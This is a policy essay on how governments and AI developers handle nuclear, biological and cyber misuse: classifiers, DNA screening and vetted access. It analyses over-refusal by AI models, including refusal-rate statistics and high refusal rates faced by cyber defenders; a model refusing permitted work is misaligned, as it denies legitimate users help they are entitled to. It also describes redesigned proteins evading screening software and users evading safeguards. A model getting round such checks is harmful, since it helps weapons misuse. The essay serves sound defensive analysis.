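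Ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that, under the "born secret" doctrine, Restricted Data is classified from the moment somebody produces it, whether that person works in a weapons laboratory or is a student working alone. Anyone who communicates it with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that others will use it to do so, can face a fine and imprisonment. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

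The government used that power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public sources. The government accepted that the science was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before. The judge, with some apprehension, blocked the article until the case could be heard. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar material.

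### Whether a model's answer can be secret

When asked, a language model can combine public facts into an explanation that no single source contains, roughly as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson therefore think a developer whose chatbot explained how to build a bomb could well be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had learned only from public documents.

The law may treat open-weight models differently from models that a company runs itself. A company can filter its own model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would count as Restricted Data. Filters don't give this protection once the weights are public, so the weights themselves might count as Restricted Data if somebody could retrieve the secret information from them. The developer might then break the law by publishing the model.

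The intent requirement may not protect developers much. In the 1979 case, the judge largely inferred the "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could do the same to a developer, especially one that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models. If they are right, a company could reduce its legal exposure by saying less about the dangers, while most transparency rules aim to make companies say more.

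Their reading may be too strong. The ruling they rely on was preliminary and binds no other court. When private parties generate information without a government contract, the Code of Federal Regulations also allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify it as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. Two officials cannot rule on millions of chatbot answers, and a company cannot know in advance how they would rule. The Act may therefore help the government stop a release or prosecute a leak, but a developer cannot work out from it what to block.

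Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance on how developers should test their models. They note that informal conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but smaller ones will need a proper procedure.

The Act also affects which governments can write the rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons that their models helped people create, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may leave states no room to regulate nuclear information. If a state wrote a single rule on CBRN information, a court might therefore strike down the nuclear part and leave the biological part in force.

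### How the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier

To block dangerous nuclear answers, a developer has to recognise information that it may not be allowed to know. The NNSA and Anthropic divided this work. They began testing together in April 2024 and, with the Department of Energy's laboratories, produced the nuclear classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025.

1. NNSA staff, who know the secrets, carried out their year of red-teaming.
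2. The agency used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators. These separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that it could share with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to show the agency its users' conversations.
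5. Anthropic ran the classifier on the prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the test.
6. Anthropic put the classifier to work on a percentage of Claude's traffic.

Anthropic says that the hardest part was getting a secretive agency and a private company to work together, and that the technical work was easier. The indicators had to be general enough to share but specific enough to be useful, and only people with clearances can judge how much the classifier misses because of that compromise.

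In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed worrying prompts, which made up 5.2% of the worrying prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. About 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were therefore worrying, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A run of 80 without a false alarm is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%, by the method used to set an upper limit for events that have never happened. This limit applies only to conversations like those in the test, which presumably concerned nuclear subjects. If 100,000 harmless chats a year touched on such subjects (an invented figure), a rate of 3.7% would mean 3,700 false alarms, or about 300 hours of work for human reviewers at five minutes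 each. A company could manage that, but it would be wrong to describe the classifier as free of false alarms.

When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic's second check, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

Anthropic cites an accidental test as evidence that the classifier catches real threats. Some of its red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, which the classifier flagged. This is encouraging, but professional testers may write more obvious prompts than a careful spy would. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic.

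Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Adoption was voluntary, and the announcement named no company that had adopted the approach.

### Government testing since 2024

For a time, the US government had public instructions to test AI models routinely for nuclear risks. In October 2024 the White House (2024) ordered the Department of Energy to develop rapid testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, in facilities that could use Restricted Data. The department had to complete its first evaluation of a leading model within 30 days of receiving it, testing the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. Each year it had to report to the President on its findings, any corrective action it recommended and whether its methods were adequate. These duties applied to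 agencies, and developers could still choose whether to hand over a model.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced that order in June. The public text does not require testing of commercial models for nuclear risks. It directs several agencies, including the Department of Energy, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology, and these may include joint red-teaming. A classified annex was due within 90 days. Testing for nuclear risks may well continue under the annex or the department's general powers, but the public can no longer read what the testers must do.

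The NNSA has also lacked equipment. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems, is investing $28.4 million in three of the agency's projects, including one for AI testing. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* states that limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The investment began in December 2025, more than a year after the White House asked for rapid testing.

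Three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026 that allow testing in classified environments, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Other agencies can take part through a joint taskforce, which could give nuclear specialists access to these companies' models. An executive order that the White House (2026) issued in June goes further for cyber misuse by setting up classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities and having the director of the National Security Agency decide which models cross a threshold. A nuclear threshold could use much the same procedure.

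### Objections to the arrangement

Outsiders cannot check secret tests of AI models for nuclear risks, so the public has little choice but to trust the institutions that run them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". However, the NNSA's testing lets agencies evaluate claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances, as the Federation's *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends.

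The government and Anthropic could make half of the test public. Harmless questions are not secret, so university physicists could write several thousand of them, and Anthropic could publish how many its classifier flags. The other half, which measures the detection rate, has to be restricted to people with clearances. A weapons laboratory that had no part in building the classifier could repeat that half, and members of Congress with the right access could read the results.

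Another worry is that companies will block ordinary questions about physics or policy. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) notes with concern that AI companies, reactor suppliers and plant operators have proposed using language models in the nuclear industry, so such questions may become more common. Anthropic describes its classifier as a monitoring tool, so a student whose question it wrongly flags may never notice. The student would still lose some privacy, because the company examines the conversation more closely.

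Critics can also argue that the real barrier to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Phillips thought his design showed that plutonium needed stronger protection. Zhang and Henderson similarly ask whether governments should rely more on later measures if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. OpenAI also cites the difficulty of obtaining material as one reason it sets no nuclear thresholds.

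This is a good argument against spending less on guards because a classifier exists, but a weaker one against the classifier itself, which inconveniences legitimate users little and might help if somebody obtained material. A government that already had the material but lacked design experience might gain even more from a model's help, though it could also use an open-weight model.

The last objection is that private firms gain access to state secrets. The classifier is a poor example of this, because the NNSA chose what to put on the list and withheld the rest. Other projects bring companies much closer to classified work. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency has authorised its first cloud service for secret and Restricted Data, together with Amazon. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test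 Vehicle*, the NNSA's head writes that the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up research with AI, will use classified data to improve warhead designs.

Defenders of these projects can reply that private contractors have run American weapons laboratories for decades. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets private parties get permits for access to Restricted Data, though only for civil uses of atomic energy. AI adds a new danger, because a model trained on secret data may reveal it to users. The White House's 2024 order listed this among the risks of government AI. A rule could require agencies to keep any model trained on Restricted Data, including copies and later versions, off public networks.

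The state also comes to depend on the company. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not release its technology for "any lawful use", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The dispute did not concern the NNSA, but it shows that a voluntary partnership can quickly come under strain. A statutory testing duty would be less vulnerable to such disputes.

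### What other domains could copy

Several parts of the nuclear arrangement do not depend on secrecy law. A government can give developers indicators without explaining the intelligence behind them. Developers can test on artificial prompts, have outside specialists check the labels, and try a classifier on part of their traffic first. The same methods could be used against cyberattacks, drawing on what cyber agencies know about hostile groups. The November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would extend the nuclear approach to a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government agencies would set the levels, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

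Other features depend on the state knowing more than anyone else. The NNSA can say with authority which answers are dangerous because it maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The state's monopoly on this knowledge was never complete. A work by Toby Ord, which Hatz reviews, documents how Soviet spies got past the security of the wartime bomb project. The state has hardly any such monopoly in synthetic media, because the thing a developer is missing is usually the consent of the person in the picture, and no agency holds a list of who has agreed.

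Biology is the hardest case to judge. Governments hold some secret knowledge about biological weapons, so they could write indicators for developers. But most of the relevant science is published in journals, and researchers around the world use it to make vaccines. Biologists may also be less willing to accept secrecy than physicists were. *Security Classification of Information* attributes the physicists' acceptance of peacetime controls partly to their work on the secret wartime project, and most biologists have no similar experience. A biological version of "born secret" would classify discoveries as soon as scientists made them, including those that other scientists need to develop a treatment.

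## Rules for biological misuse

Since biology has no scarce material to guard and most of its science is public, the rules concentrate on what biologists use and buy. AI companies put safeguards on their general chatbots, and companies that make DNA to order check what their customers buy. Governments are also starting to consider how to handle specialised programs that design proteins and genomes. The chatbot safeguards concern a handful of large AI firms, while rules for design programs would concern many university laboratories and start-ups. DNA screening falls to suppliers, who may never learn whether AI played any part in an order.

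### Safeguards on general models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. The company had not shown that the model could give people with basic technical training serious help towards a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. That July OpenAI switched on its strongest biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

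Anthropic's new safeguards centred on classifiers that check questions and answers in real time and can stop the model partway through a reply. In 2025 they targeted a narrow class of weapons information, especially long sequences of help that would take someone through the whole process. A student could still ask how a virus enters a cell. Anthropic has since broadened the restrictions for Claude Fable 5.

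Mistaken refusals affect legitimate biologists most. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that a version of their classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. A redesign described in January 2026 had a refusal rate of 0.05%. These averages look small because most conversations have nothing to do with biology. If one conversation in fifty were about biology and all the refusals fell there, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that Claude refused 2.5% of biological conversations, and people who study dangerous pathogens would be refused more often than that. Both reported figures predate the wider restrictions on Fable 5.

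Vetted access restores much of the lost use to people whom a company can verify. A professor at a well-known university can prove a legitimate purpose more easily than a doctoral student, a small start-up or a scientist in a country that the company does not serve. A regulator who wants to know how much legitimate use the safeguards prevent should therefore ask developers for refusal rates among biologists, including those who applied for vetted access but did not get it.

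Developers still decide most of these rules for themselves. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 asks them to give the government access to their models voluntarily but does not make them seek approval, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for mandatory third-party testing covering risks that include biological weapons. Under California's law and the EU's code of practice, the largest developers write down how they manage such risks, but neither text lists the biological questions a model must refuse.

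None of this covers open-weight models, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that China's AI industry relies more on them. This is a good reason to add checks that do not depend on which model somebody used.

### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is a program trained on biological data that helps people design proteins or other biological agents. Some predict the shape a protein will fold into, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does, while others propose proteins that do not exist in nature. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes these tools as producing DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that *Science* published a study in August 2026 in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, and the work could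 lead to new treatments.

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual rules for AI suit biological design tools badly. One common approach is to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, a thousand times lower than the one for general models. RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding program, needed at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, about 270 times fewer than the biological threshold. Training it would have cost about $10,000 in 2023, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $63 million.

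President Trump revoked that order in 2025. Its threshold would have covered some later programs, such as ESM3, a 2024 protein model whose training took about 10^24 operations. But compute is a poor guide to danger in biology. The drug-discovery program that listed toxic molecules ran on an old laptop, and its toxicity data made it dangerous. A lower threshold would mostly add harmless programs to the regulator's list.

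Refusals are also hard to transfer from chatbots to design tools. A person's request to a chatbot often reveals its purpose, but a person using a design tool may enter only a protein structure, and a drug developer might enter the same one. The tool's maker could compare each result with known toxins, but Moulange and colleagues expect such filters to struggle with designs that have no natural counterpart. Many makers also publish their tools' weights, so users can run the tools without the filter.

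Regulators also have no short list of companies to oversee, because academic laboratories and start-ups around the world build these tools, often without the money or staff for strong security. American export controls largely exempt software that its authors have published openly, and most open-source licences disclaim liability for misuse. A rule against free publication would damage research, because other scientists rely on it to check and build on the work.

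Moulange and colleagues list 25 possible measures and consider seven particularly promising:

- testing tools for dangerous capabilities
- ways for users to report flaws
- hosting a tool online so that only authenticated users can query it
- identity checks on users
- screening of DNA orders
- security for laboratory equipment
- shared infrastructure for hosting models

Online hosting and identity checks cannot work once a tool's weights are public. Small laboratories also cannot afford these measures, so Moulange and colleagues suggest that governments pay for secure hosting. They describe their proposals as theoretical and in need of testing.

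Restricting the release of an AI model may limit access to its capabilities only briefly. In November 2024 Google DeepMind made the weights of AlphaFold 3 available only to academics who applied for them and accepted non-commercial terms. That same month a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, an open program with similar accuracy.

Newer proposals focus more on the data that such teams need. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. In February 2026 a group of academics proposed in *Science* that biological data should have security levels like those for laboratories. Most data would stay open, and only approved researchers could use the small part that links genetic changes to dangerous traits, such as how easily a virus spreads. The British government is also considering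 whether to intervene in partnerships between AI firms and institutions with large genome datasets, according to The Straits Times.

Controls on data fit biology better than controls on compute, because the most sensitive measurements probably come from a fairly small number of laboratories that already work under safety rules. However, these controls can do little about data already published, and in late 2026 they are still mostly proposals. The EU's planned Biotech Act would set up an Advisory Group on Biosecurity to monitor risks from AI models in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, but this monitoring would not itself impose a duty on the makers of design tools.

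### Screening orders for DNA

Most designs are harmless until someone turns them into physical material. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist suppliers, which can check an order without knowing whether the customer used a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook.

A supplier makes two checks. The sequence check compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, so the software should flag an order for a gene from the smallpox virus. Vaccine developers need such genes too, so the supplier then makes a customer check, looking into the buyer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

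Many gene synthesis suppliers screen orders voluntarily under a common protocol from their industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack, an executive at one of these suppliers, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that Congress should make screening compulsory. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale.

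The American government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2024 it made screening a condition of federal research funding in the life sciences, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules in May 2025. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats.

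Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers that use software verified by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST will also keep the list of dangerous sequences and red-team both the software and the suppliers. An institution can lose its funding because of one researcher's violation, and violators may be ineligible for funding for up to five years.

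The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) would apply to everyone who supplies listed biological products, regardless of who funds the research.

| | United States: policy of November 2026 | European Union: proposed Biotech Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Anyone who supplies a listed product |
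| What triggers the checks | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code | Every sale of a listed product, with some relief for customers verified in the past five years |
| Customer check | Suppliers verify customers | Suppliers verify identity and assess whether the customer has a legitimate need |
| Benchtop machines | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use | The machine must contain a screening mechanism |
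| Reports | Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI | Suspicious orders go to a national contact point within 24 hours |
| Records | At least eight years | Three years |
| Status in late 2026 | Phased in, with full force in October 2027 | Still under negotiation |

The American policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker would presumably look for such a supplier. A future president could also rewrite the policy. NTI wants Congress to merge a House bill and a Senate bill into a law that covers every supplier. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory screening would help responsible companies, because suppliers that refused to comply would lose access to the American market.

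Support for a law making screening compulsory is unusually broad. Life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for one on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who backed the letter. ChinaTalk notes that the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, so the suppliers' own requests for regulation are more persuasive than the AI executives' support. However, large suppliers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

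European ministers agreed in June 2026 on a directive in the Biotech Act package, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but the screening duties are in a separate regulation. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that Austrian legislators were still debating the package in October. Britain has had only voluntary guidance since 2024, but its ministers are considering a law that would require suppliers to check customers and report warning signs.

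Customers can also order DNA from abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so a strict American law would leave many suppliers uncovered. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That incentive would probably work for large exporters, but not for suppliers that sell only in their own country.

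### Testing the screening software with redesigned proteins

Sequence checks work by resemblance, so they may miss a dangerous protein that has been altered enough to look unfamiliar. Researchers led by a team at Microsoft tested this in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used openly available design tools to produce about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the sequences through the kinds of screening software that suppliers use.

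Before the fix, the software could not reliably detect the altered versions. The researchers worked on updates with the software's makers, who released them before the paper appeared. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the versions the researchers judged most likely to work like the original protein.

The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. The 97% figure measures only how the updated software performs, not how suppliers use it. A supplier that has not installed the update gets no benefit, and one that has may still mishandle an alarm. Checking customers gives suppliers a second chance to catch the remaining 3%, but only if they check every customer, because in many systems the software's alarm prompts the closer look.

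The researchers and the journal withheld the sensitive data and methods. People who want them must apply to a biosecurity organisation, which checks who they are. This is a working example of the managed access that others propose for biological data, though it covers only one study.

Screening needs regular retesting because the threats change. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio warn that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further updates. They also say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because scientists have become better at assembling genomes from short pieces. The American threshold of 50 nucleotides partly addresses this. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences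 in realistic tests. They accept that they may have to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less robust.

### The focus on a lone amateur with a virus

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to a meeting with officials next to the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Hersman and Nelson (2026) retell this story in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* and argue that policy has focused too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little on states, organised groups, chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person.

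They have a strong point about testing. Making the nerve agent sarin involves entirely different steps from making a virus, so a model that fails to help with one may still help with the other. Past attacks also support their view. The Oregon poisonings, the Tokyo release and the American anthrax letters all involved bacteria, and none could have started a pandemic like the one in the virus scenario. Hersman and Nelson add that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one.

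There are good reasons for the emphasis on viruses, however. A chemical attack harms the people near it, while a contagious virus can spread around the world, so even a small chance of a pandemic may account for most of the expected deaths. Chatbot safeguards also make the most difference to people who lack expert colleagues, because a state weapons programme already employs specialists and can run an open-weight model in private.

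Developers' plans are also broader than the criticism suggests. OpenAI's biological threat model covers experts as well as novices, and chemical agents as well as biological ones. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers, in their reports, and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted chemical attack as a credible concern, alongside biological and cyber attacks.

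These replies justify putting pandemics first, but not leaving out a test for chemical weapons, which would take few resources by comparison. The argument about expertise also applies only to chatbots. Moulange and colleagues expected skilled, well-resourced people, including those in state programmes and existing research facilities, to be the first to misuse design tools. Rules for design tools should therefore start with experts, although rules for chatbots can reasonably start with novices.

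DNA screening can detect orders for some toxins as well as viruses, because the databases include toxins and a protein toxin has a gene that a supplier can recognise. Sarin has no gene, so companies that sell chemicals should carry out the relevant checks. A law that covers both chemical and biological misuse therefore still needs separate duties for DNA suppliers and chemical suppliers.

### When the user is a working scientist

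The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for years and had helped investigators examine the spores. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If Ivins sent the letters, a customer check would not have stopped him, because he worked for a respected institution and had an obvious need for anthrax.

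Customer checks mainly catch outsiders. The warning signs in the EU's proposal include an affiliation that the supplier cannot verify, an intended use that does not match the buyer's job, and delivery to a home address. A scientist who orders through a university shows none of these signs. The proposal exempts people who pass a listed product to a colleague with the same employer. This is sensible for everyday laboratory work but leaves insiders to the employer's controls. The proposal would also have governments raise awareness of insider threats.

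Breaking a rule is also weak evidence of bad intent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes legitimate researchers who deliberately bypass shipping rules because the paperwork slows their work, and treats them as a separate danger from people who want to cause harm. The scientists in Anthropic's records who evaded its restrictions may have had equally ordinary motives. Someone who asks to keep an agent's identity vague could be hiding a weapon or protecting an unpublished discovery from a rival.

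Rule-writers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking for proof of approval instead of motives. A chatbot company could require a scientist who wants help making a pathogen more transmissible to show that a biosafety committee has approved the project. The EU has already proposed that suppliers ask for such documents where they apply. The scientist would then have to describe the work to people who understand it, and a refusal would no longer depend on a classifier's reading of a few sentences.

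Approvals help least against a government that wants a weapon, since its institutes can approve their own staff. They would not have stopped Ivins either. The chatbot company sees an insider's questions, the DNA supplier sees the orders, and the employer sees who uses the freezers, but none of them sees everything. Sentinel Bio wants to develop ways to pass signals of misuse to the police, which could bring this information together. Most of the people recorded in such a system would probably be innocent, so the rules would have to limit who can search it, for what reason and for how long.

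## Rules for cyber misuse

A programmer who maintains software may give its code to an AI model and ask where the weak points are. A thief who wants to break into a company that uses the software may ask the same question about the same code. The programmer may also ask for a working exploit, because running one is a common way to prove that a flaw is real and that a repair worked. Unlike the thief, the programmer has permission to test the system, but the model cannot tell this from the code.

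Rules that block whole topics seriously hamper cyber defenders, because finding and testing flaws is a security team's daily work, whereas most biologists never need help with a dangerous pathogen. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. The hypothetical classifier that wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless security requests is an extreme version of the same problem.

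### Laws and customs older than AI

Computer-crime law already depends on whether a person had permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 punish people who enter a computer system without authorisation, whether they type the commands themselves or have an AI agent do it. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people who look for security flaws in good faith. But prosecutors act after the break-in, and they have to find and arrest a culprit who may live in a country that won't cooperate.

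Security researchers customarily handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and only then publishes the details. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The deadline pressures makers who would rather ignore the flaw, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it.

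Legislators have added reporting requirements. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. In the United States, a 2022 statute directs the federal cybersecurity agency to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These requirements apply whether or not the attacker used AI, which is sensible because victims rarely know.

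Reporting duties fall on the people who make or run the affected systems. They do not cover an AI company whose model has found thousands of flaws in other people's software, so what that company does with its findings depends on its own disclosure policy.

### Checking the user instead of the question

Vetted access is AI companies' main new response to cyber misuse. When an attacker and a defender would make the same request, the company can check who is asking. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and by April was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Individuals prove their identity online, while companies apply through an OpenAI representative.

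OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what users can do once they pass the checks. When asked for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a tool that looks for vulnerable versions of the software. The same model wrote the exploit when its safeguards were set for verified defenders, but declined to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a smaller group could use for authorised testing, did try it. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable.

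In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security. In both tiers, users may only make requests about systems they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test. This term of service applies the same test as computer-crime law. OpenAI can check who the customer is, but it must largely rely on what the customer says about each target.

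In April 2026 Anthropic first gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing widely used software, and in June it announced about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it opened three tiers of access to a wider range of applicants, under conditions set out in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

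| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| What applicants show | Identity or business registration, and a description of their work | Also evidence of skill and standing, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and background checks on staff | Also authority to test such systems, and what the tier below does not let them do |
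| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It normally keeps records of what members do so that it can review them if something goes wrong. It also requires members to replace their access keys every seven days, because anyone who steals a vetted user's key has that user's privileges while the key works.

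These programmes give AI companies a good deal of power over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Besides identity, Anthropic considers whether a foreign government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. An honest security firm may therefore lose contracts to a rival with better tools because of where it is based. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, but it keeps the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion. A law that relied on such programmes should require written reasons and an appeal to somebody outside the company.

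The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) mentions complaints from researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models without guardrails. The complaint is strongest for work that open-weight models already do well, since refusing it does not hinder attackers.

In August Anthropic began putting Mythos 5 inside security products that return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. These products can help defenders who would never pass the checks for direct access, or who lack the staff to use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this design on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. A hospital without a security researcher can use such a product, but a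 researcher probably cannot use one to follow an unexpected clue.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The programmes have found many flaws, but far fewer have been repaired. Anthropic's own count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, can be compared over time. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

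| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

Human review and repair are the bottleneck in fixing flaws. Outside security firms reproduce and assess some flaws before Anthropic reports them, which limits how many it can report. Anthropic sends others straight to maintainers without that check, sometimes at their request, and these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports by November. Maintainers then have to design a repair, which took two weeks on average for serious flaws in the spring, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code move much faster. Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after it released a code-scanning tool.

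The 90-day convention works poorly at this scale. By 2 November, all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had been with their maintainers for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 known patches were for these flaws, 967 of the reports, or 61%, would still have had no known fix. Some of these reports will be mistaken or describe flaws that maintainers have decided to leave, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make quietly. Publishing the rest on schedule would show attackers which flaws remain open, while delaying publication would reduce the pressure on maintainers to fix them.

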